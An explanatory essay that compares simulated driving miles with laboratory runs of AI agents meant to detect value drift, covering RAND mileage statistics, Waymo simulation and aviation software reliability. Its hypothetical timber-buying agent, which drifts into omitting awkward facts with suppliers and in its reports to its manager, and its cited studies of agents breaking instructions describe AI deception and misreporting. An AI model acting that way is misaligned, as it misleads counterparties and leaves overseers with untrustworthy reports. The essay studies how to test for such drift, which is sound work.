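# Simulated driving miles as a precedent for treating laboratory runs of AI agents as deployment experience

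## What simulated miles and laboratory drift experiments are meant to show

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving in a car. A company like Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has to judge whether its system is safe before it sends out cars with nobody at the wheel. Serious crashes are rare, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2016 that demonstrating safety by road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, and they have long argued that it can supply much of the evidence that road driving would.

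Researchers who study AI agents face a newer version of the same problem. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. Many agents now carry memories from one job to the next, and their behaviour can shift as these accumulate. Laboratories hope to find out in a week whether an agent that behaves well on its first day will still behave well after six months. Their reasoning is much the same as that of the driving companies, which have a long public record to check it against.

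### How developers test a driving system

A road mile is a mile that the system drives on a public road. During most of a system's development, a trained operator sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A road mile with no human driver in the car is called a rider-only mile. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo enters a new area in stages. People drive there first, then the system drives with an operator aboard, and the operator leaves only after a formal review.

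Road driving is slow and expensive, and testers can't choose when dangerous moments occur. On a closed course, a private test track, staff can stage such a moment and repeat it. Engineers also use the track to check the simulator. They brake the real car hard and see whether the simulated car behaves the same way under the same braking.

A simulated mile is a mile that the same software drives in a computer-generated or replayed world. The simplest version is open-loop replay, in which engineers run new software on the recording of an earlier drive. The other cars move exactly as they did that day, whatever the tested car does. If the new software brakes two seconds sooner than the old, the van behind does not slow down in response. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company article from August 2026, calls replay insufficient for this reason. In closed-loop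 simulation, the other road users react to the tested car, so the van may slow down. But the result then depends on a model of how people drive, and Webb and colleagues conceded a fair degree of uncertainty about how humans would have reacted in any given case.

Developers also test each software version against a scenario library, a stored collection of traffic situations, many of them dangerous. Waymo takes some of its scenarios from road and track logs and writes others from scratch. One of its programmes contains thousands of situations in which only immediate braking or steering prevents a collision. Engineers compare the system's performance in these situations with that of a simulated reference driver whose reaction times come from data on real people. A single entry, such as "a car cuts in from the left", can cover a great many tests because it does not specify the speeds, the gap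 or the weather. Each combination of these is a separate case, and there are too many to run them all.

The cases that matter depend on where the car will drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system was designed for. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists what it usually covers: types of road, traffic, weather and light, and the mapped area. The domain may include or exclude heavy rain, for example, but it does not specify how often heavy rain falls. The operational profile gives the frequency of each situation in actual use. Two cities can share a design domain but have quite different profiles if one is wet for half the year and the other for three weeks.

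Mile-based testing samples situations at their natural frequencies, while scenario-based testing uses situations chosen because they are hard. Scenario-based testing lets the tester skip the long uneventful stretches between critical moments, but according to the *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024), somebody then has to choose the catalogue of scenarios. Both kinds of testing can be done in a simulator or with a real car. A developer can simulate a million miles of ordinary traffic, which is mile-based testing, or stage one difficult cut-in on a track, which is scenario-based.

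Regulators have begun to write simulated evidence into law, but only alongside track testing and real-world trials. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must use all three kinds of evidence to make their case, and their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The first international standard for judging the simulators themselves was published that November. It covers how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

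### Value drift in agents that remember

For a long time developers could test a language model once, before release, and rely on the result until the next version, because the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stayed fixed and nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call such a system frozen and describe three ways newer systems differ. Some adapt within a session and lose everything when it ends. Some write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. Others, still mostly found in research, change their weights during use.

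Value drift is a lasting change, during use, in the goals or priorities an AI agent acts on. Suppose a furniture maker has an agent buy timber, with instructions to keep costs down and deal honestly with suppliers. After each negotiation, the agent writes itself a short note on what worked. In the third week, it accurately notes that a supplier cut its price after the agent mentioned a cheaper rival quote but left out the rival's two-month delay. The agent retrieves this note before the next negotiation, does the same again, and writes another. By the fifth month it has dozens of such notes and routinely leaves out awkward facts, first with suppliers and then also in its reports to the purchasing manager. A test on the first day would have correctly found the agent honest, and nobody has changed the model or the instructions since.

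Goal drift has to be lasting, so one misleading e-mail in week three, followed by months of honest ones, is only a lapse, and a wrongly remembered price is an error of fact. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly separates goal drift, in which biases accumulated in memory pull behaviour away from the original instructions, from the slow corruption of an agent's knowledge and the decay of its skills.

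It is still unclear how common value drift is in real use. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they tended to break their instructions more often as a session went on, particularly under pressure from arguments that appealed to values they already held. It concluded that an initial compliance check is not enough. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out the hypothesis that repeated modification will generally make an aligned system misaligned, but they judged it probably false for the agents of the time. Their small experiment gave mixed results. Neither study followed an agent through months on a job, which is the case the timber example describes.

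### Months of use in days

A developer needs the answer before deciding whether to release an agent, and by the end of a six-month trial a newer model would probably have replaced the one being tested. The trial would also produce only one history. Copies of the same agent that work for different people accumulate different memories and diverge, so a developer would need many trials. Waiting until after release doesn't solve the problem either. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest every copy each time it adapts to its user.

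The proposed laboratory environments put an agent through prolonged interactions over many sessions, with many such histories running in parallel. Emulated users react to what the agent does. At regular intervals, the testers pause the agent's learning, measure its abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue. In driving terms, this is closed-loop simulation. Many existing tests of agent memory are more like open-loop replay, since the agent answers questions about a fixed past history. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that these tests do not check whether experience during deployment improves what the agent does next.

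Laboratory runs save time mostly by cutting out the waiting between negotiations. If the timber agent negotiates four times a week, it completes about a hundred negotiations in six months, and a laboratory can run those back to back. *EMIP* (2026), a platform for long-running agent studies inside the game Minecraft, also lets researchers speed up the simulated world's clock, but the benefit is limited because the language model and human participants still need time for each action.

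*MicroVerse* (2026) is a recent example of such an experiment. It placed 25 agents in a simulated world, all running on the same model but with characters ranging from helpful to ruthless. It tested three water costs with three random seeds each, for a total of nine runs of up to 300 "ticks" of simulated time. The paper presents this as a trial of the measuring instrument, too small to support conclusions about agents in general. Unlike a mile, a tick has no fixed length, so it takes judgement to say how much of an agent's working life 300 ticks represent.

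A laboratory step is one unit of an agent's activity in an artificial environment, whether a tick, a task or a negotiation. A deployment step is the same unit in actual use. In the analogy, a laboratory step relates to a deployment step as a simulated mile relates to a road mile. The other terms correspond as follows.

| Driving | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Road mile | Deployment step |
| Simulated mile | Laboratory step |
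| Operational design domain | The jobs, tools and permissions the developer intends for the agent |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of task, user and pressure comes up in real use |
| Scenario library | A stored set of staged temptations and conflicts |
| Crash | A lasting change in the goals or priorities the agent acts on |

Researchers measure failures against exposure, the amount of use, which is counted in miles for cars and in tasks or agent-days for agents. A full-length run, which follows one agent from the start to the end of the deployment period that the claim is about, has no obvious equivalent in driving. Researchers can count crashes per mile without following one car for its whole life, because its software is the same at the end of a mile as at the start. An agent with a memory changes slightly with each step, but the parallel with driving assumes that many short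 runs can add up to a long one.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

"Simulation works" can mean that simulation helps engineers find and fix faults, or that its results count as evidence of how often the finished system will fail. The first can be true when the second is false, and much of the argument about simulated miles confuses the two.

Software engineers have long distinguished debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to driving in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They separate the two by whether the tests come from the operational profile, which is necessary for estimating a failure rate but not for finding faults.

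When the aim is to find faults, deliberately hard scenarios can be more effective than ordinary miles. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 situations in ordinary driving, and engineers repair it as soon as a test exposes it. After 1,000 situations sampled as they occur, the chance that the fault remains is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. If hard scenarios expose it once in 100 tests, the chance that it remains after 1,000 tests is (1 − 1/100)^1,000, or about one in 23,000. More generally, let q be the fault's frequency in real driving, d the chance that one chosen scenario exposes it, and t the number of tests. The expected failure probability after testing is q(1 − q)^t with mile-based testing and q(1 − d)^t with scenario-based testing, so hard scenarios reduce it more whenever d is larger than q.

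Targeted tests don't always find faults sooner than ordinary miles do. If the fault occurs in one very common kind of situation and the testers spread their effort evenly over a hundred kinds, ordinary miles would find it sooner, because nearly all the testers' effort goes to the other kinds. Finding more faults also need not make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of those faults could leave the risk almost unchanged.

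Estimating the rate takes different information. Divide everything the car may meet into n kinds of situation. If pᵢ is the share of kind i in actual use and θᵢ the chance of failure when it comes up, the overall chance of failure per situation is

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ.

Suppose a car meets only two kinds of driving situation. Ordinary traffic makes up 999 situations in 1,000, and the car fails in one in a million of them. Sudden cut-ins make up the remaining one in 1,000, and the car fails in one in 100 of those. The overall rate is about 11 failures per million situations. A test library in which half the situations are cut-ins would show about one failure in 200 tests, some 450 times the overall rate. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each kind of situation by its share of real driving, if the shares are known, but those of rare events are hard to measure. If cut-ins actually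 make up two in 1,000 situations, the same car's true failure rate is nearly twice as high.

Simulation fidelity, or how closely results in simulation match results in the real setting, also matters. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts: chance error in the simulated sample, chance error in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. More data shrinks the first two, but the bias is the same after a billion simulated miles as after a thousand unless somebody improves the simulator. Bias is less of a problem for finding faults, because a simulated crash that could never happen on a road does little more than waste some of an engineer's time. But a real hazard missing from the simulator is dangerous whether the claim is about finding faults or estimating performance on the road.

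Waymo has used simulation for both purposes. Its collision scenarios mainly test whether the car can cope with particular emergencies. It uses simulated deployments, as Webb and colleagues call them, to estimate the rate at which collisions would have occurred. Engineers either run a software version against old driving logs, or let it drive real roads with an operator aboard and simulate only the moments when the operator took over. Webb and colleagues held that neither simulation nor driving alone gave enough information for a confident decision.

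Laboratory drift experiments can likewise be used to find faults or to predict behavior in deployment. When an agent in a crude simulated office slides into dishonesty, its developers learn that this can happen and have something to repair, perhaps the rule by which it writes notes to itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends long simulated runs before deployment, which is reasonable advice for catching faults. A developer who cites a hundred runs without drift as grounds for expecting six steady months is using them to make a prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues also seek to predict behavior when they ask how probable it is that a system develops an undesirable profile over typical sequences of inputs. To answer, a laboratory would need to know what those sequences look like over months of use and how closely its emulated users resemble the people the agent will work for.

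## How many miles a safety claim needs

RAND's 2016 estimate, from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, starts from how rarely people crash. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about one seventieth, so the fleet's record provided almost no evidence about whether its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

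Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below some limit, how far it must drive to measure that rate to a given precision, and how far it must drive to show that it fails less often than human drivers. A failure can be a death, an injury or a crash, depending on which the tester chooses to count.

### Driving without a failure

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of a mile without failure is then R = 1 − F, which engineers call the reliability. If every mile has the same chance of failure and no mile affects another, the chance of n miles in a row without failure is R^n.

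Suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as the limit the tester wants to rule out. It could still complete n failure-free miles by luck, with probability R^n. If that probability is only 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the car is better than the limit, and the tester has 95% confidence. In general, the confidence is

C = 1 − R^n.

Rearranging gives R^n = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and so

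n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For the human death rate, F is 1.09 in 100 million and R is 0.9999999891. With C at 0.95, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or −2.996, and the bottom is −0.0000000109. Dividing gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years.

The 95% means that a car right at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty, not that the car is 95% likely to be safer than the limit. The distance required also depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% requires about 420 million.

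When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so at 95% confidence the formula reduces to n = 3/F, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after n failure-free miles, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 30 million miles with no deaths, the tester can therefore claim a rate below 10 deaths per 100 million miles, but that limit is still about nine times the human rate. More common events require fewer failure-free miles, 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, and the hundred-car fleet could drive either distance within about two months.

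The car industry has the same rule in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise in a driving system even when nothing in it has broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write the standard's stopping rule for test driving as

τ = −ln(α) / A,

where τ is the distance to drive, A is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is the risk of passing a system that only just exceeds it. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three. The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which occasionally brakes for no reason. The system may do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

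If the system brakes for no reason before the distance is complete, it fails the test. The engineers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. They can decide beforehand to allow some failures, but then the test must be longer. At the human death rate, a test that allows one death takes 435 million miles at 95% confidence, and one that allows two takes 578 million.

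### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

No large fleet will drive forever without a death, so a tester will eventually want to know the actual rate. If a fleet has x failures in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. The random variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. Once there are more than about 30 failures, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x/n on either side of the estimate. Dividing this by the estimate itself gives the relative error,

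δ = 1.96/√x, and so x = (1.96/δ)².

To get within 20% of the true rate, the tester needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die, before the tester had that estimate. Driving that far would take the hundred cars 400 years.

Showing that the car is better than people takes a different calculation. Let H be the human death rate and λ the car's true rate. The tester wants the upper end of the car's confidence interval to fall below H:

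λ + 1.645√(λ/n) < H, and so n > λ × (1.645/(H − λ))².

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end of the confidence interval matters. If the car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the formula gives about 5 billion miles.

But a tester who drives 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. The expected result is exactly the pass mark, so chance will push the measured rate above it about half the time. To raise the probability of detecting a real improvement, called the power of the test, from 50% to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the 1.645. The distance then grows to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same power would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. American drivers cover that distance in less than a month, so the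 evidence could accumulate quickly once such cars were common, but not before their release.

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes | Failures expected over that distance at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 3 |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million | 96 |
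| A 20% improvement on the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million | 124 |

The last column shows why rarer events take more miles to test. Each test needs enough miles to expect a fixed number of failures at the human rate, whichever kind of failure it measures. Deaths are about 70 times rarer than reported injuries, so every test on deaths takes about 70 times as many miles as the same test on injuries. For the same reason, the safer a car is, the more miles it takes to measure its failure rate to a given precision.

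A large improvement over human drivers is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If a test covers 578 million miles and allows up to two deaths, a car that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers passes about 87% of the time. The formula above doesn't work here because its approximation needs about 30 failures. It would give 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that even a perfect car has to drive. The hundred cars would still take 26 years to drive 578 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers can't establish safety by test driving before release holds for a fleet of that size.

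A regulator could instead require only that the car not be much worse than human drivers. If the car was in fact better than human drivers, meeting that standard would take fewer miles.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation engineers met this difficulty long before there were driverless taxis to test. Civil aircraft requirements allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of this kind had prompted their work on whether anyone could show that software met them.

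In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center addressed this problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is the RAND formula with inputs in place of miles. A program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies running continuously, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

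Butler and Finelli also examined the available shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. In theory, this works very well if the versions fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers of very reliable software also couldn't safely assume independence just because they had seen no joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a team could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, assume independence,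 and underestimate the true failure rate by a factor of about 300.

They found one favourable case, a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the billion-to-one claim takes only 16 days to test. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time. An agent that negotiates over timber four times a week looks more like the program with monthly inputs, but the calculation treats every input as an independent trial, and the agent remembers its earlier negotiations.

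Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. They took an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

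t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a period without failures, there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free, and about a one in eleven chance that a period ten times as long will be. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing, but most of the final confidence then comes from those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before testing begins. One way to limit the influence of such beliefs is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the data and a few prior beliefs.

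They also had test data from a command and control system, which showed how quickly the returns from debugging diminish. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and each later repair removes a smaller part of the risk.

Safety claims are easier to test for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate in the aviation requirement. Car fleets can also be much larger than anything a software laboratory could run in the early 1990s, so a test that was infeasible for flight software may be only slow and expensive for cars.

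### What the formulas assume

All of these figures assume a constant failure rate, meaning that every unit of exposure carries the same independent chance of failure. This is not strictly true of driving, since a mile past a school at closing time is more dangerous than a mile on an empty avenue at dawn. The variation matters little as long as the test miles have the same operational profile, or mix of conditions, as later use. Littlewood and Strigini held that a program's reliability is also always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

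Independence can fail in less obvious ways. A flaw in a map may affect every car that passes a certain junction, or a storm may confuse many cars on the same night. Suppose failures always come in groups of five. At a given failure rate, there are a fifth as many separate events, so a tester needs five times as many miles to rule that rate out. The 275 million miles needed to test the death rate becomes almost 1.4 billion. Even a single crash that kills two people violates the independence assumption slightly, because the two deaths are related.

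The vehicle also has to stay the same throughout the test, but a driverless car's software keeps changing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each new software release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. Suppose a developer releases a major update every three months and the fleet drives 50 million miles in that time. If nobody dies, the rule of three only supports a claim that the release causes at most 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

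To claim more, the developer has to count miles from earlier releases, which is reasonable only if the updates since then did not make the car more dangerous. Most updates probably don't, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that they could see no way to be sure of a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

Jang proposes pooling the evidence partially, so that the estimates for each city and each release draw on data from the others but the model doesn't treat them as identical. With 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, each city's own record received between 12% and 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate, and the combined record received the rest. An insurer who added up all the miles would be assuming a uniformity that the data don't support.

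A failure rate that changes during a single period of use is harder to estimate than a constant one. Butler and Finelli noted that testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in that period, with the system placed in a state that matches that point. They expected this to take even more testing, which matters for any agent that changes as it works.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known number, which they said made their figures optimistic. Many crashes go unreported, and adding estimates of the missing cases raises the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and the crash rate from 190 to 382. The human rate also changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design, so a car 20% safer than drivers in 1994 would have been 27% more dangerous than drivers in 2013.

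The national rate may also be the wrong comparison for taxis that work mainly on city streets. Waymo puts the human rate on the streets its cars use at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, almost five times the RAND injury figure. With that benchmark, the failure-free distance for injuries falls from 3.9 million miles to about 800,000. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because RAND counted injured people, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes where someone was hurt and adjusts for unreported cases.

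### The thresholds against the mileage of 2026

Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of a hundred cars was larger than any they knew of, but ten years later it looks small. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. The imaginary fleet would take more than two years to drive the roughly 51 million miles Waymo added in those three months. Waymo averaged nearly 4 million miles a week over that period, close to the pace of over 4 million that it has given. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in early July and reached about 360 million by early December.

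The fleet has driven far enough to answer all of Kalra and Paddock's questions about injuries and crashes. The failure-free test no longer applies, because Waymo's cars had been in about 180 crashes with a reported injury by the end of June. But that is enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within about 15%, on the assumptions above. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many over the same distance, a much larger difference than the 20% improvement in the table.

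The fleet has driven more than the 275 million miles in RAND's benchmark for deaths, but the benchmark assumes no fatal crashes. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death may not have been the first, because Waymo's published figures group deaths with serious injuries, and that category contained about three crashes up to the end of June. The RAND benchmark includes every road death, whoever caused it, so the fleet no longer met the no-failure condition by August at the latest.

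With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in the spring of 2027 at its present pace. With two, it rises to 578 million, which the fleet would reach around the end of that year. These dates are optimistic because a tester has to fix the number of permitted deaths in advance, and raising it after each death makes the test easier to pass.

Another car hit the man first in the Dallas crash, so it may seem unfair to count the crash against Waymo. If a tester counted only deaths that the automated system caused, the record might still be clean, but the human benchmark would have to change in the same way. If that halved the human rate, the failure-free distance would double to 550 million miles, which is also out of reach for now. The RAND benchmark is somewhat harsh on a single fleet, though, if every fatal crash the fleet is involved in counts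 against it. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one, but the death would count against both cars.

The remaining thresholds for deaths would take much longer to reach. At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need some 40 more years to measure a death rate similar to the human one to within 20%, and more than 50 to show a 20% improvement with 80% power. Showing a 5% improvement would take about a thousand years. A fleet ten times as large could cover the 8.8 billion miles needed for the first measurement in about four years, but its software would change many times in that period.

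## The case that simulation can replace most road driving

In 2020 Waymo's simulator covered about 20 million miles a day. At that pace it would pass RAND's 275 million miles in two weeks, and it could start again with every software release without anyone getting hurt. It would need about a year and a half to cover the 11.3 billion miles required to show a 20% improvement in the death rate, while Waymo's present fleet would need more than 50 years. If engineers learned as much from a simulated mile as from a road mile, most of the difficulty that Kalra and Paddock described would go away.

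Developers also argue that a simulated mile can be worth more than a road mile, because engineers can choose what happens in it.

### What Waymo's simulated miles count

Waymo announced in July 2019 that it had passed 10 billion miles in simulation and 10 million on real roads, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) still used the 10 billion figure, comparing it with 20 million road miles. But by April 2020, Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020) put the simulation total above 15 billion, and later totals are vaguer.

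| Date | Simulated miles | Road miles given alongside |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Over 10 billion in total | 10 million |
| April 2020 | Over 15 billion in total, about 20 million a day | Over 20 million |
| February 2023 | Tens of billions | Tens of millions, of which over 1 million rider-only |
| February 2026 | Billions | Nearly 200 million fully autonomous |
| August 2026 | Tens of billions, period unclear | Over 200 million fully autonomous |

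Waymo likened one day of simulation in 2020 to more than 100 years of driving. This compares only distance. A car driving nonstop at an average of about 23 miles per hour would cover 20 million miles in a century.

In August 2026, Waymo mentioned the millions of miles its cars drive each week and added "tens of billions in simulation" in brackets, which could be a weekly figure or a running total. A running total seems more likely, because even at the 2020 pace the simulator would have reached about 60 billion miles by then. A weekly figure would mean that it now runs more than a hundred times as fast as in 2020. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, so a total of 60 billion would mean about 220 simulated miles for each driverless mile, compared with 1,000 for each road mile in 2019.

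Many of these miles repeat one another. In 2020 Waymo's engineers picked the most interesting encounters from the road, produced many variations of each, and added invented scenes. They also replayed recorded road miles with each new software release (Waymo, 2020). Replaying 20 million road miles for ten releases would add 200 million miles to the total without adding any new traffic. The total also includes miles from every software version since the programme began, so no single version has driven close to 15 billion miles.

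Some of the simulated miles also come from training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that learns to drive in the simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which good driving earns a reward. Crashes are expected while the software is learning, and they are weak evidence of how the finished version will drive. Neither the 2020 total nor the 2026 total separates training miles from testing miles.

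Part of the programme resembles ordinary driving. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) introduced a simulator for whole journeys, from a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco to an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. The simulator draws the behaviour of other road users from distributions based on Waymo's own driving, government crash data and studies of ordinary drivers. Ideally, a simulated tailgater fails to brake in time as often as a real one. Such miles could support an estimate of how often the car fails, whereas a million simulated difficult left turns would need at least a correction for how rare those turns are.

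### Scenes the fleet never met

A world model is an AI system that learns from video and other sensor data to predict what happens next in a scene. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, while most simulation models in the industry, according to Waymo, learn only from recordings made by the developer's own cars. Waymo then trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings, the laser measurements of distance that its cars use alongside cameras. The published examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

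Engineers can change what the Waymo car does in a scene, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Simulators that rebuild a street from recordings tend to break down visually if the car strays far from its original route, because the cameras never recorded the street from there. The world model generates the missing views.

Engineers can also rearrange the roads, the traffic signals and the other road users, or type an instruction that changes the weather, the time of day or the whole scene. They can convert someone's dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers these conversions its most realistic simulations because they come from actual footage.

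All this clearly helps developers find faults, because they can now test situations the fleet has never met. But generating an elephant on the road doesn't show how often elephants appear there, and the model learned how traffic behaves around one from videos, if at all. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi, a rival developer, reports a 99.7% realism score for its own simulator, while the researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings have doubts about relying on generated worlds.

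Waymo concedes that longer scenes, such as negotiating passage in a narrow lane, are harder to simulate. The longer a simulation runs, the more computing it needs and the harder it is to keep the quality stable. Waymo has built a more efficient version of the model to simulate longer scenes. The limit may not matter much for driving, where most crashes develop within seconds, but a trial of the timber agent would have to keep its suppliers, their prices and their past promises consistent over a hundred negotiations.

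### Why developers prefer to choose their miles

Most road miles are uneventful. A car on an empty highway makes few decisions, and a second thousand such miles adds little to the first. Engineers want to see rarer situations, such as an aggressive driver shooting out of a driveway, which Waymo estimates might take hundreds of thousands of miles to come up. In 2020 its test cars drove hundreds of thousands of miles a week on public roads, so they might have met that driver about once a week, and engineers could not have chosen the speed or distance.

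A simulator can recreate a road encounter on demand. Waymo's 2020 safety report gives the example of a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where a flashing yellow arrow lets cars turn left if they can find a gap in the oncoming traffic. Engineers built a virtual copy with the same dimensions. They turned one real encounter into thousands of tests by varying the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, a process they call fuzzing, and by adding pedestrians, motorcycles and zigzagging joggers. The software learned to inch forward at the arrow and slot in behind the oncoming cars.

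Engineers can then test each new software version on the whole collection before it drives on a public road. The old and new versions meet the same cars at the same speeds, so engineers can trace a difference in the results to the software. On the road, the new version might do better only because it met easier conditions. Testing this way also partly addresses Littlewood and Strigini's worry about bad repairs. If a repair makes the car worse at some kind of left turn, the tests will show it, provided the collection includes that kind of turn.

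At Waymo, a software version that passes in simulation usually goes to the test track next, then to a few cars on public roads, and gradually to the whole fleet. Waymo uses the road driving to check what the simulator has already found.

This is a strong argument for finding most faults in simulation. Engineers can also get a failure rate from the same tests, but they have to use a statistical method to correct for the extra hard cases.

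### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often than they really occur, and then counting each result for less. Let P(x) be how often situation x comes up in real driving, and q(x) how often it comes up in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

θ̂ = (1/n) × [f(x₁)P(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)P(xₙ)/q(xₙ)].

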